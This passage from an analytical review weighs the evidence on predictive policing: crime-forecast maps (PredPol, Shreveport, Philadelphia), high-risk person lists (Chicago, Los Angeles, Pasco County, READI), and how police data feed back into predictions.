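Five of the paper's seven authors had ties to PredPol. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company, and the acknowledgements disclose that three others sat on its board of advisors. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. These affiliations do little to undermine the accuracy result, which rests on simple counts and a fair test. They matter more for the crime result, which depends on how the data are analyzed and has not been reproduced by any independent team in the trials below. The paper also projects savings of $17.3 million a year for Los Angeles, again compared with no patrols in the boxes. By the same method, patrols in the analysts'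 boxes would save $8.2 million.

### Why a hit rate below 1% says little

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the news organization The Markup, seems to contradict the accuracy result. It reported that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions the same company's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018 matched a crime later reported to police. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

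The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) used fairly generous criteria. It counted a prediction as correct if a crime of the right type occurred in the predicted box at any time during a shift of nearly 12 hours, and it enlarged each box from about 500 feet on a side to 600. It left out the few boxes that officers had visited, where a patrol might have prevented the crime.

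But a hit rate depends on how many predictions the software makes. It made about 80 predictions a day for Plainfield, while police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. Even if each of those crimes had matched one prediction, the hit rate would have been only about 1.4%. In the Los Angeles division where the model beat the analyst by the widest margin, 46 crimes fell in roughly 4,700 boxes, a hit rate of about 1%.

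A more informative measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. That is about the same as the model's best result in Kent, although the two checks covered different crimes and different shares of the land. The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but did not report how many crimes random boxes or an ordinary hot spot map would have captured. Without that comparison, the Plainfield check doesn't show that the software was worse than the alternatives, but it does show that an officer who visits a predicted box should almost never expect a crime there during that shift. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that besides wasting time, sending police somewhere can lead to harm.

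The Plainfield data also can't show whether acting on the forecasts would have reduced crime, because police there hardly used them. Officers entered 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes, and officials said even these visits were coincidences. The department had paid $20,500 for its first year of forecasts.

### Three readings of the null result in Shreveport

In 2012 police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a model they had built. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014), from the nonprofit research institute RAND, calls the test the first published randomized trial of predictive policing. The model estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot square over the next month. Its seven inputs included recent property crimes, vandalism, juvenile arrests and 911 calls about disorder. Analysts colored squares orange if the chance was 40% to 60% and red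 if it was higher.

The department randomly assigned six districts, matched by crime level, to two groups of three. For 29 weeks, officers in the forecast districts worked overtime in the colored squares. Officers in the control districts also worked overtime against property crime, but in places where crimes had already clustered. The two groups worked fairly similar hours, about 5,200 in the forecast districts and 6,000 in the control districts. The trial therefore compared forecasting with ordinary hot spot policing, as in Los Angeles.

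Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the forecast group and 24 in the control group, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54. These figures give a 95% confidence interval of 121 fewer crimes per district to 89 more, or a 34% reduction to a 25% increase.

RAND gives three possible reasons the trial found no significant drop in crime: it was too small to detect one, police did not carry out the plan, or the theory behind the program was wrong. A department might run a larger trial in the first case, manage the program better in the second and abandon it in the third.

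**Low power.** The evaluation includes enough data to work out what the trial could have detected. Before the trial, the forecast districts averaged about 51 property crimes a month each. The change from one year to the next had a standard deviation of about 16 crimes a month in the forecast districts and 12 in the control districts. Three districts over seven months give 21 district-months per group, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

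√(16.05² / 21 + 12.28² / 21) ≈ 4.4 crimes per district per month

The chance of a statistically significant result reaches 80% when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Here, that means a drop of about 12 crimes a month, or 24% of the starting level, beyond any decline in the control districts. The table shows the same calculation for other effects.

| True reduction compared with control districts | Fewer crimes per district per month | Chance that the trial would detect it | Districts per group needed for an 80% chance |
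|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 | 9% | 71 |
| 7.4% | 3.8 | 14% | 33 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 21% | 18 |
| 20% | 10.2 | 64% | 5 |
| 25% | 12.8 | 82% | 3 |

If forecasting had reduced crime by 7.4%, about six out of seven trials like this one would have missed it. Shreveport has only 13 districts, so no seven-month trial there could have reliably detected such an effect. Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each month in a district as independent of the others.

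Implementation was weak. Commanders were supposed to agree on a common strategy at monthly meetings, but these never took place. In two of the forecast districts, officers working under a dedicated sergeant looked for people committing minor violations and asked them about local property crime. In the third, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy and still had to answer calls. Officers' total hours fell from 1,144 in August to 410 in September. Some staff were ill or on leave, and officers in the third district had better overtime available elsewhere and too few cars with air conditioning.

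Property crime in the two better-supervised districts was 35% lower than in their control districts over the first four months. The timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that the program worked until the effort declined. The two districts did best relative to their controls in September, after most of the drop in hours. The pattern reversed in November and December, when the control districts greatly increased their own operations to stop thefts of holiday presents. RAND also points out that the two groups had diverged by as much several times in the five years before the trial.

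Some of the evidence that the theory was wrong does not depend on crime counts, which makes it especially useful in such a small trial. The predicted squares changed so little that analysts soon stopped running the model more than once a month. Officers who received new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. The model also overestimated risk. When the department tested it on the second half of 2011, high-risk squares had a predicted chance of at least 60% of a crime in a given month, but only about 25% of them had one. However, staff had chosen the model over another method partly because it identified some places that police had overlooked.

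Low statistical power is the only certain explanation, and better implementation alone would not have let the trial detect a modest benefit. But the stable maps give reason to expect a small benefit. If a forecast sends officers to mostly the same blocks as a count of last year's crimes, even a perfect trial will find little difference. A department can use its own records to check how much the two overlap before buying a forecasting system.

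These distinctions are easily lost in summaries of the study. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*, written for police, classifies the trial as rigorous and its outcome as "no evidence of an effect". Both labels are accurate, but a police chief could take them to mean that the trial showed there was no effect.

### What officers did with forecasts in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues took the forecast as given and asked what police should do with it. They used HunchLab, a commercial program that combined crime history with data such as household incomes, vacant housing, and the locations of schools and bus stops. None of the researchers had a financial interest in the program.

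Each day the program chose three 500-foot squares in each of 20 police districts. The researchers randomly assigned the districts to four groups of five:

- In awareness districts, officers heard about the squares at roll call and paid attention to them when they could.
- In marked car districts, officers also had a dedicated patrol car for the squares.
- In unmarked car districts, the dedicated car was unmarked and its officers often wore plain clothes.
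- In control districts, police carried on as usual without the program.

The trial ran during the day for three months in 2015 to test the effect on property crime. The researchers then reassigned the districts and ran it in the evening for three months to test the effect on violence.

In the target areas, marked car districts had 31% fewer property crimes than control districts. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from 73% fewer to 78% more. Property crime was an estimated 11% higher in awareness districts and 13% higher in unmarked car districts, with similarly wide intervals. Violent crime was higher in all three groups than in the control districts, but these differences were not significant either.

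Twenty districts is a large number for a policing trial, but the target areas were so small that very little crime occurred in them. A 500-foot square in Philadelphia is not much more than a city block, and each prediction applied to a single eight-hour shift. The researchers added the neighboring squares to their analysis because officers had to drive through them anyway. Even so, the target areas in the five control districts had a combined total of only 68 property crimes over three months, and 24 violent crimes in the evening phase. A 7% reduction from 68 would be about five crimes, but the difference between two such totals typically varies by about 11 through chance alone. Smaller squares give officers a more precise forecast but make it harder to find out whether the patrols work.

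The study's design also limited HunchLab's performance, so the program might do better in normal use. It had to choose three squares even in quiet districts, and it varied its choices slightly at random because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring.

Even if the 31% reduction is real, it amounts to about four property crimes per district over three months, or one crime prevented for roughly every 170 hours of a dedicated car, often with two officers. The benefit would be larger if it lasted beyond the shift. In the eight hours after the shift, property crime was also about 40% less likely than in the control districts, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

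The marked car result can't show whether the forecast helped, because the control districts had no dedicated car. The same car might have done as well patrolling the blocks that had the most crime the year before. The awareness group came closest to testing the forecast alone, and it showed no sign of a benefit. This fits the view that information by itself changes little, but the estimate is too imprecise to support that view strongly.

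### More favorable results outside randomized trials

Several cities have reported better results from comparisons that weren't randomized. According to the R Street Institute, crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones where police tried PredPol in 2013, while it rose in zones without the software. But if police chose zones where crime was unusually high, crime might have fallen there anyway.

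The R Street Institute is more positive about risk terrain modeling, which forecasts crime from features of a place such as liquor stores, bus stops and vacant buildings. It cites evaluations in five cities, including Newark and Kansas City, in which acting on these maps reduced crime. The response often went beyond patrols. The Markup reports that in Newark, the analysis linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organization used the analysis to decide which lots to develop first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. Changes like these could reduce crime even if police already knew which lots were dangerous, so the evaluations are better evidence for the interventions than for the forecasts.

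The most interesting favorable study is from Milan, where the economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni evaluated a program called KeyCrime. The city has two police forces with the same objectives, and only one used the program (*Algorithms are our next weapon in fighting crime*, Bangkok Post), so he could compare them. In *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, Mastrobuoni (2019) found that the program increased the share of crimes that police solved. The crime trend also had a large downward break when the program was introduced. The result for solved crimes is more convincing because it comes from comparing the two forces, whereas something else that changed in Milan at the same time could explain the break in the crime trend.

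Unlike a crime map, KeyCrime uses victims' reports and camera footage to link commercial robberies to the same offender. It is meant to help police arrest that person rather than deter whoever is nearby. One person's series of robberies may offer much more specific clues about the next one than a neighborhood's crime rate does. An arrest can also end the series, while a patrol's effect may last only a few hours. The evidence from Milan therefore gives good reason to think that prediction can help detectives, but it is only weak evidence that maps can help patrol officers.

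Reviewers have found few studies strong enough to settle whether predictive crime maps reduce crime. In *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, Lee, Bradford and Posch (2024) sorted 161 articles into four categories by strength of evidence. According to the R Street Institute, only six met the highest standard, which required a randomized field test that also accounted for crime moving elsewhere. *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the National Academies' record of an expert workshop, includes Lee's view that more randomized trials, among other things, could help validate the models.

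Many police departments have stopped using predictive crime maps without waiting for further evaluations. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the police department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology firm, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own product, but told The Markup that it had not bought any of the crime prediction code.

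## Whether lists of high-risk people prevent shootings

The best-studied police list of high-risk people, in Chicago, had no detectable effect on whether the people on it were shot. The argument for such lists is that even in the most violent neighborhoods, only a small share of residents shoot someone or are shot, so a list of names might help police more than a map of blocks. A later Chicago program used predictions to find men and offer them jobs and therapy, with more promising but mixed results.

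### How Chicago chose 426 people

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police department introduced in March 2013. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had built a model to predict who would become a homicide victim, using records of people whom police had arrested together.

The model had only two inputs. One was how many of a person's co-arrestees had later been killed. The other was how many other homicide victims had been arrested with one of the person's co-arrestees. Suppose police arrested Adam with Ben, and later arrested Ben with Carl, who was then killed. Ben has one direct link to a victim and Adam has one indirect link. Adam's score does not depend on his own record of violence.

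The model counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. The predicted risk rose increasingly steeply with the number of links, reaching thousands of times the general public's risk for some people. The researchers didn't trust such extreme values, so they capped the score at "500+".

The department planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of its 22 districts, plus everyone whose score was at the cap. But a central police unit reviewed the names using its own intelligence and left off some high scorers. Some districts with few high scorers also listed people with lower scores. The department had refused to randomize who was listed, but these departures from the plan left many unlisted people with scores similar to listed people's.

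### What happened to the people on the list

The evaluators drew their comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with at least one direct or indirect link to a homicide victim. They gave each person a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that police would list someone with that person's age, arrest record, police contacts and links. A person with a p of 0.5 had a weight of 1, while one with a p of 0.01 had a weight of about 0.01. After weighting, the group carried as much information as about 273 people. Listed people still had higher average scores (269 against 209), so the evaluators also adjusted their estimates for this difference.

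The table shows outcomes over the following year. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Likelihood relative to comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.7 |

The results for victims are too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The increase in shooting arrests is statistically significant, but it is based on nine listed people and five in the matched group. The evaluators also tested four other outcomes, and a simple correction for multiple tests would raise the p-value from about 0.01 to 0.07.

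If the increase is real, listed people may have committed more shootings, or police may have caught more of those who did. The department told the evaluators that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, which supports the second explanation. Another possible explanation is that the unit that reviewed the names kept people whom officers already suspected of violence. The matching could not account for suspicions that weren't in the data.

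Saunders and colleagues also found that homicides across the city fell when the list began, but the list probably did not cause the decline, because homicides were already falling. The drop was 3.9 a month, compared with a long-run average of 38, and was statistically significant. But in placebo tests, which repeated the analysis as if the list had started in an earlier month, all six false starting dates, from October 2012 to March 2013, produced a larger drop than the real one.

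### What commanders did with the names

Headquarters gave district commanders little specific guidance on using the list and expected them to tailor their own response. The evaluators observed 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered to their superiors for crime in their districts. In 68.8% of them, nobody mentioned the list, and in another 12.5% somebody acknowledged it without further discussion. In the rest, senior officers gave some advice, which included no longer arresting listed people for minor offenses and finding ways to detain them for longer. The evaluators saw no sign that anyone followed up.

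According to interviews in all 22 districts, officers in seven districts went to find listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to contact listed people if they happened to notice them, and five districts combined the two approaches. Only one district had a formal program, in which the commander and a nonprofit worker visited people to warn them of their risk and offer services. It covered less than 5% of those listed.

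Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have a recorded street contact with police, though officers may just have been more likely to record contacts with people on the list. Most already saw police often, with an average of about 19 past arrests, so one more conversation with an officer seems unlikely to keep them from being shot.

RAND's three explanations for the null result in Shreveport (low power, weak implementation and a mistaken theory) remain possible here. But implementation was so limited that the study provides little evidence about whether a serious effort to protect the people on the list would have worked.

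### A high relative risk and few victims

Even an excellent response could not have changed Chicago's homicide total much, because very few of the people who died were on the list.

| Group | People | Homicide victims in a year | Rate | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.70% | 1% |
| Not listed, but linked to a past victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% | 16% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% | 62% |
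| No arrest record | almost 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% | 21% |

People on the list were about 24 times as likely to be killed as people with an arrest record but no link to a victim, yet only three of the 426 were killed that year. A program that prevented all three killings would have had to reach 142 people for each life saved, and would have reduced the city's homicides from 405 to 402. A program that halved the risk would have had to reach 284 people for each life saved.

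A drop of three deaths a year, or one every four months, would have been too small for the citywide analysis to detect, because its estimate of the change in homicides had a margin of error of about 3.7 a month. The analysis could have detected a benefit only if the list had also prevented many killings of people who weren't on it.

### From 426 names to 399,412 scores

Chicago kept expanding the program anyway. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. The later versions covered everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, even for a nonviolent misdemeanor, but left out shooting victims whom police had never arrested. Every sworn officer could now look up the scores, though having a score was not the same as being on the original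 list of 426.

Officers often misunderstood the scores. One district commander guessed that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police records identified 16.3% as confirmed members. The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person's score stayed the same during that time even if their risk changed.

The program's purpose had also widened. The department used the scores to help choose people for warnings and social services, but its rules let commanders use them when selecting people for tougher prosecution. People who received a warning could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if they had no convictions. Officers put scores in arrest reports, and the department sometimes sent them to prosecutors.

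Nobody evaluated versions two to five of the model. When Saunders and colleagues published their study of the first version, the department announced that it was already using the fifth. A department that replaces its model faster than researchers can study it can always call a disappointing result out of date. Chicago ended the program on November 1, 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

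### Los Angeles and Pasco County

Los Angeles also kept lists of people, under a program called Operation LASER. Its designers compared removing violent repeat offenders from a neighborhood to removing tumors with laser surgery. Under the 2017 rules, a person received five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for each violent arrest and each gun incident in the past two years, and one for each relevant police contact. Each police area was supposed to designate the 12 people with the most points as its "Chronic Offenders".

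The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that actual practice was much looser. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among the 255 whose points were broken down by category, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Five of the eight areas that inspectors visited took informal suggestions from officers, and two did not use the points system.

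The response varied just as much. Two of those areas did nothing about the people they listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact them every day. Almost 30% of the people in the database had no follow-up recorded. When officers went to check on someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time.

LASER's research partner, which had helped design the program, credited it with reducing homicides in the first area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But this was only one area, and police had also increased patrols in its crime hot spots, so we can't tell how much the list contributed. The inspector general could not measure the list's overall impact, partly because the records often did not show whether an arrest or stop was related to the program. The department scrapped LASER in April 2019. Government Technology's *LAPD Pulls Plug on Another Data-Driven Crime Program*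 reports that the decision followed concerns about unfair targeting of Black and Latino communities.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, was much more persistent. From 2013 to 2022, it classified some people as "prolific offenders" and visited them more often, including at home, according to the *Order* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Four residents sued. One had been on the list, and the other three were parents of people on it. They said deputies had also cited them for things like long grass, missing mailbox numbers and chickens in the backyard. In *Case Closed*, written for the law firm that represented the residents, Wilson (2024) quotes a deputy's email: "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison."

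The sheriff's office used people's criminal histories to decide whom to watch in future. It told Insurance Journal (2021) that this was not predictive policing because it relied on those histories, but most risk scores also rely on criminal history.

In August 2024 the court found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but left for trial whether deputies had violated the residents' rights in practice. The parties settled that December for $105,000. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that deputies' checks went beyond the permission any visitor has to knock on a door and interfered with family relationships. The sheriff promised not to bring back a substantially similar program, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement. The sheriff denied liability in the agreement, and no court ruled on the visits themselves, though Wilson calls the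 settlement an admission that the program violated the Constitution.

The case did not test whether the program reduced crime, but it showed that visits can continue without a score. In January 2023 the sheriff's office began a new program for "focused offenders", which had no objective scoring but still allowed checks on people selected for it.

### Predicting who will be shot

Shootings may still be predictable even though these lists failed. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Chicago police records with 1,411 inputs, covering people's arrests, their experiences as victims and the histories of people connected to them. They tested it on 327,181 people over an 18-month period not used in training.

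They chose to predict victims rather than arrests because fewer than 10% of nonfatal shootings in Chicago in the early 2010s led to an arrest. By contrast, most gunshot victims get medical care, and Illinois requires healthcare providers to report gunshot injuries to police.

Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6%) were shot within 18 months, 106 times the citywide rate. But those 83 made up only 2.0% of the city's 4,244 victims, so a program that halved the risk for all 500 would reduce shootings by about 1%. Among the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk, 486 were shot, so halving their risk would reduce shootings by about 6%. A simple linear model with ten inputs achieved much of this accuracy, identifying 419 victims in a group of the same size.

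The researchers also checked whether the model exaggerated the risk for Black residents, who appear in police records more often. On average, its predictions for them matched the rate at which they were shot. Still, a program that served only the people at highest risk would reach mostly young Black men and almost no women. The model also couldn't score a third of victims because they had too little recent contact with police.

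Heller and colleagues argue against using these predictions for policing. Police would be watching people because someone might shoot them, and the researchers have no evidence that the same people are likely to shoot others. A mistaken stop also does more harm than a mistaken offer of help, and most people on even this list will not be shot.

### Offering jobs and therapy

READI Chicago used a closely related model to offer help. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of the program with 2,456 men. The model identified some of them, outreach workers who knew the neighborhoods referred others, and the rest came from jails and prisons. The program offered one group 18 months of subsidized work with cognitive behavioral therapy, in which participants practiced slowing down and responding differently in a conflict. The control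 group could use whatever other services were available. The program did not give law enforcement information about the men it selected.

The trial reached people in great danger. Before it began, 35% of the men had been shot, and over the next 20 months the control group suffered 11.4 shootings and homicides per 100 men. Even so, 55% of those who received an offer attended at least one day.

The main outcome was an index that gave equal weight to shooting and homicide victimizations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. READI had no statistically significant effect on the index (p = 0.21). Participants had 64% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides, but this was not significant after correction for testing three components (p = 0.15). They had 18% fewer shooting and homicide victimizations and 13% more arrests for other serious violence, but both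 estimates were very uncertain.

The results were much better for men referred by outreach workers. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimizations by 45%, although the second result was only borderline significant after correction (p = 0.06). The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than one chosen after seeing the data.

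A further, exploratory analysis suggests that outreach workers and the model each contributed useful information. At every level of predicted risk, men referred by outreach workers were later involved in more gun violence than men referred by the model, so the workers evidently knew about dangers that weren't in the records. They also passed over some men they thought weren't ready to take part. But violence fell only among their referrals who also had a high predicted risk. This supports the view that people have useful information a model lacks, although the workers used it to choose whom to help rather than whom to detain.

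### How much the response explains

Chicago's police list and READI had similar estimated reductions in shooting victims, about 20% for the list and 18% for READI participants (READI's figure includes homicides), but neither estimate was statistically significant. The programs differed more on shooting arrests, which rose among listed people and fell among READI participants. Police could use the list to look for suspects, so the rise in arrests doesn't necessarily mean that listed people committed more shootings. READI did not give police its list, so its decline in arrests is more likely to reflect a change in behavior.

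Better prediction may account for some of the difference. The first Chicago model used two inputs, while READI drew on a much richer model and on outreach workers and staff in jails and prisons. But the programs differed more in what officials did for the people identified. READI offered them a year and a half of paid work and therapy, while the earlier program mostly led to more police contact. No study has randomly assigned people from the same high-risk group to these two responses, so nobody can say exactly how much each factor matters.

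READI also suggests that a good list and a generous service are not enough, because knowing who is in danger does not show who will benefit from a particular kind of help. Men the model referred responded less to the program than men outreach workers referred, even though the model's referrals had a higher average predicted risk.

The response to being on a list matters most clearly for people listed by mistake. A man who was never going to be shot could turn down READI's offer or take a job he didn't need for his safety, but the Pasco families said that deputies kept coming after they complained.

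## Whether police data feed back into predictions

Predictions can affect the police records used to make later predictions, and the strength of this effect depends on who discovers the crime. If officers find most offenses themselves, as with drug possession, sending more officers to a place produces more records there, which can keep officers returning. If victims report most offenses, as with burglary, the records depend much less on where officers patrol, and a patrol that deters crime will reduce the number of records. Most of the evidence for feedback comes from mathematical models and simulations. Researchers have measured parts of the feedback loop in real cities, but apparently nobody has measured the whole loop.

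### How the loop works

Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug possession, but police have always patrolled one of them more and so have made more drug arrests there. A model trained on those arrests predicts more drug crime in that neighborhood, so the department sends more patrols. The officers find more drugs, their arrests go into the database, and the next forecast ranks the neighborhood high again. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The department also learns little about the other neighborhood, because few officers are there.

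Feedback is a separate problem from biased historical data. A model trained on skewed records can reproduce the skew without making it worse. In a feedback loop, acting on the predictions changes the records, so even a department that started with perfect data could end up with misleading data.

### A model with two neighborhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process with an urn that holds a red ball for each recorded incident in neighborhood A and a black ball for each one in neighborhood B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, sends its patrol to the matching neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officers discover an incident, the department adds another ball of the same color. The model assumes that officers discover incidents in proportion to the true crime rate wherever they go, which is an assumption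 favorable to the police.

If there are 60 red balls and 40 black ones at the start, and a visit to either neighborhood has a 10% chance of turning up an incident, the chance of adding a red ball today is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. New records are therefore expected to arrive in the same 60:40 ratio as the old ones. The expected split stays at 60:40 however long the process runs, even though the neighborhoods have equal crime.

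In any one city, the split of patrols shifts randomly at first and then settles. Ensign and colleagues show that the final split is a random draw centered on the starting split (from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts). If neighborhood A had 60 of the 100 starting records, it would usually end up with between 50% and 69% of patrols. If it had 6 of 10, the range would be 30% to 86%, and the true crime rate doesn't affect either range.

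Now suppose that a visit finds an incident 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. The chances of a new record are 0.060 in A and 0.044 in B, so B gets 42% of new records, more than its 40% share of the old ones. Its share keeps rising, and in the long run B gets virtually all of the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime.

The long run can be extremely long, however. If we ignore chance variation, the numbers of records in the two neighborhoods follow

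n_B / 40 = (n_A / 60)^(λ_B / λ_A)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of records and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The table uses this formula to show how many records the city would have before patrols shifted to B, starting from the same 100.

| Chance of finding an incident (A, B) | B's share of crime | Total records when B gets half of patrols | Total records when B gets 90% of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
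| 10%, 11% | 52% | 6,900 | over 100 trillion |
| 10%, 15% | 60% | 270 | 109,000 |
| 10%, 20% | 67% | 180 | 8,100 |

When crime rates are nearly equal, no city will ever record enough incidents for patrols to converge on one neighborhood. The slow correction of the original skew is the bigger practical problem in that case. When the rates differ more, a department could concentrate its patrols far too heavily within a realistic time.

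Real software can also lock in on one neighborhood much faster than the urn. PredPol highlighted the highest-ranked boxes, whereas the urn picks each neighborhood with a probability proportional to its records. If a department always sent its only patrol to the neighborhood with more records, A would get every patrol from the first day, and the department would never discover any crime in B, even if B had more of it.

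### What victims' reports change

Ensign and colleagues also consider incidents that residents report, which enter the database regardless of where officers are. Suppose residents report four incidents a week in A and six in B, matching the true ratio of crime. A police department following a forecast based only on reports would send 60% of its patrols to B.

Adding the incidents that officers discover raises this figure. Suppose the whole patrol force, if sent to one neighborhood, would discover as many incidents as residents there report. B's share would then settle at about 65%. If the force would discover four times as many, the share would settle at 75%. A steady flow of reports therefore keeps B's share from climbing to 100%, but the forecast still exaggerates the difference between the neighborhoods. When the reports are accurate, the exaggeration disappears only if the neighborhoods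 have equal crime or the department leaves discovered incidents out of the data.

### Correcting for where officers went

A department that wants to keep discovered incidents in its data can give them less weight in places where it was likely to send a patrol. In the urn version of this correction, officers who discover an incident draw a second ball and add the new record only if the two balls have different colors. If the balls are split 60:40 between A and B, a discovered incident in A has a 40% chance of entering the records, and one in B has a 60% chance.

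With equal crime rates of 10%, the chance of a new record is then 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.024 in A and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.024 in B. A and B now gain records at the same rate, so the 60:40 skew gradually fades. With rates of 10% and 11%, B gets 52% of new records, which is its true share. Alternatively, the department can keep every incident and weight it by 1 divided by the probability of a patrol, so an incident in A counts as 1/0.6, or 1.67, and one in B as 1/0.4, or 2.5. Survey statisticians use the same method, called Horvitz–Thompson weighting, when some people were more likely than others to be sampled.

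The correction requires the department to know how likely it was to patrol each place, which is difficult if officers choose where to go between calls. Every place must also have some chance of a patrol. If software sends officers only to its top 20 boxes, no weighting can recover the incidents they would have found elsewhere. Very small chances also make the forecast unstable, because one incident in a place with a 1% chance of a patrol would count as 100. A department could reduce these problems by choosing some patrol areas at random, as the program in Philadelphia did to a small extent.

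The correction adjusts for where the department sends officers. Its most important assumption is that officers are equally likely to notice and record an offense wherever they are. If they search people in A more aggressively than people in B, the correction will count the extra discoveries as extra crime.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) is the best-known demonstration of feedback with a real city's records. To measure drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

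Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. The algorithm reproduced the pattern in the arrests without any feedback, because no police acted on the forecasts.

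One simulation of feedback increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and used the new records in later forecasts. Predicted crime in the targeted places exceeded predicted crime elsewhere by a growing margin. This result shows how the algorithm responds to extra records, but the 20% is an assumption, so the simulation can't show how many extra crimes real officers would find.

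Some critics objected that the survey shows where drug users live, not where they commit drug crimes. The researchers replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016) that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than selling to occur near home. They added that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, since even representative records would become unrepresentative once police found extra crime in the targeted places. The second point is convincing about the feedback mechanism, but the racial comparison still depends on the survey.

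A more serious limitation is that PredPol said it did not use drug offenses, traffic citations or arrests to make predictions. The simulation is a warning about what would happen if a department used the algorithm on drug crime, not a description of how PredPol's customers used it. The warning is still relevant because not every department excluded arrests. Shreveport's model included juvenile arrests.

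### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

PredPol's reply depends on victims' reports being a much better guide to crime than arrests. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested what happens when victims in some places are less likely to call the police. They used a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of people who had been victims of a crime in the previous six months ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 districts, and the share of victims who reported it ranged from 13% to 33%.

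The researchers simulated six years of crime to match these rates, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a PredPol-style model on the remaining records and had it choose the city's 50 most dangerous one-kilometer squares each day. Because they knew about every simulated crime, they could compare the model's choices with the true hot spots.

Usaquén had the city's highest rate of victimization and its lowest rate of reporting. The model gave it about 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, got 126% of the hot spots it should have had. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A simple moving average of past crime produced similar errors, so a department could not avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model.

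To account for unreported crime, Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This produced roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. The adjustment multiplies every square in a district by the same number, so it can't show which squares are missing the most crimes. Finding those squares would require a separate survey of hundreds of small areas. Most surveys also ask where victims live, which may not be where the crime took place.

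Unequal reporting doesn't always disadvantage poor neighborhoods. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the districts that got too many or too few hot spots included both richer and poorer ones. In the United States, one study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found that victims reported 44% of assaults when both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. But another found that Black residents of Milwaukee became far less likely to report crimes after news spread of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Bad policing could therefore make a neighborhood look safer in the data and lead a department to neglect it.

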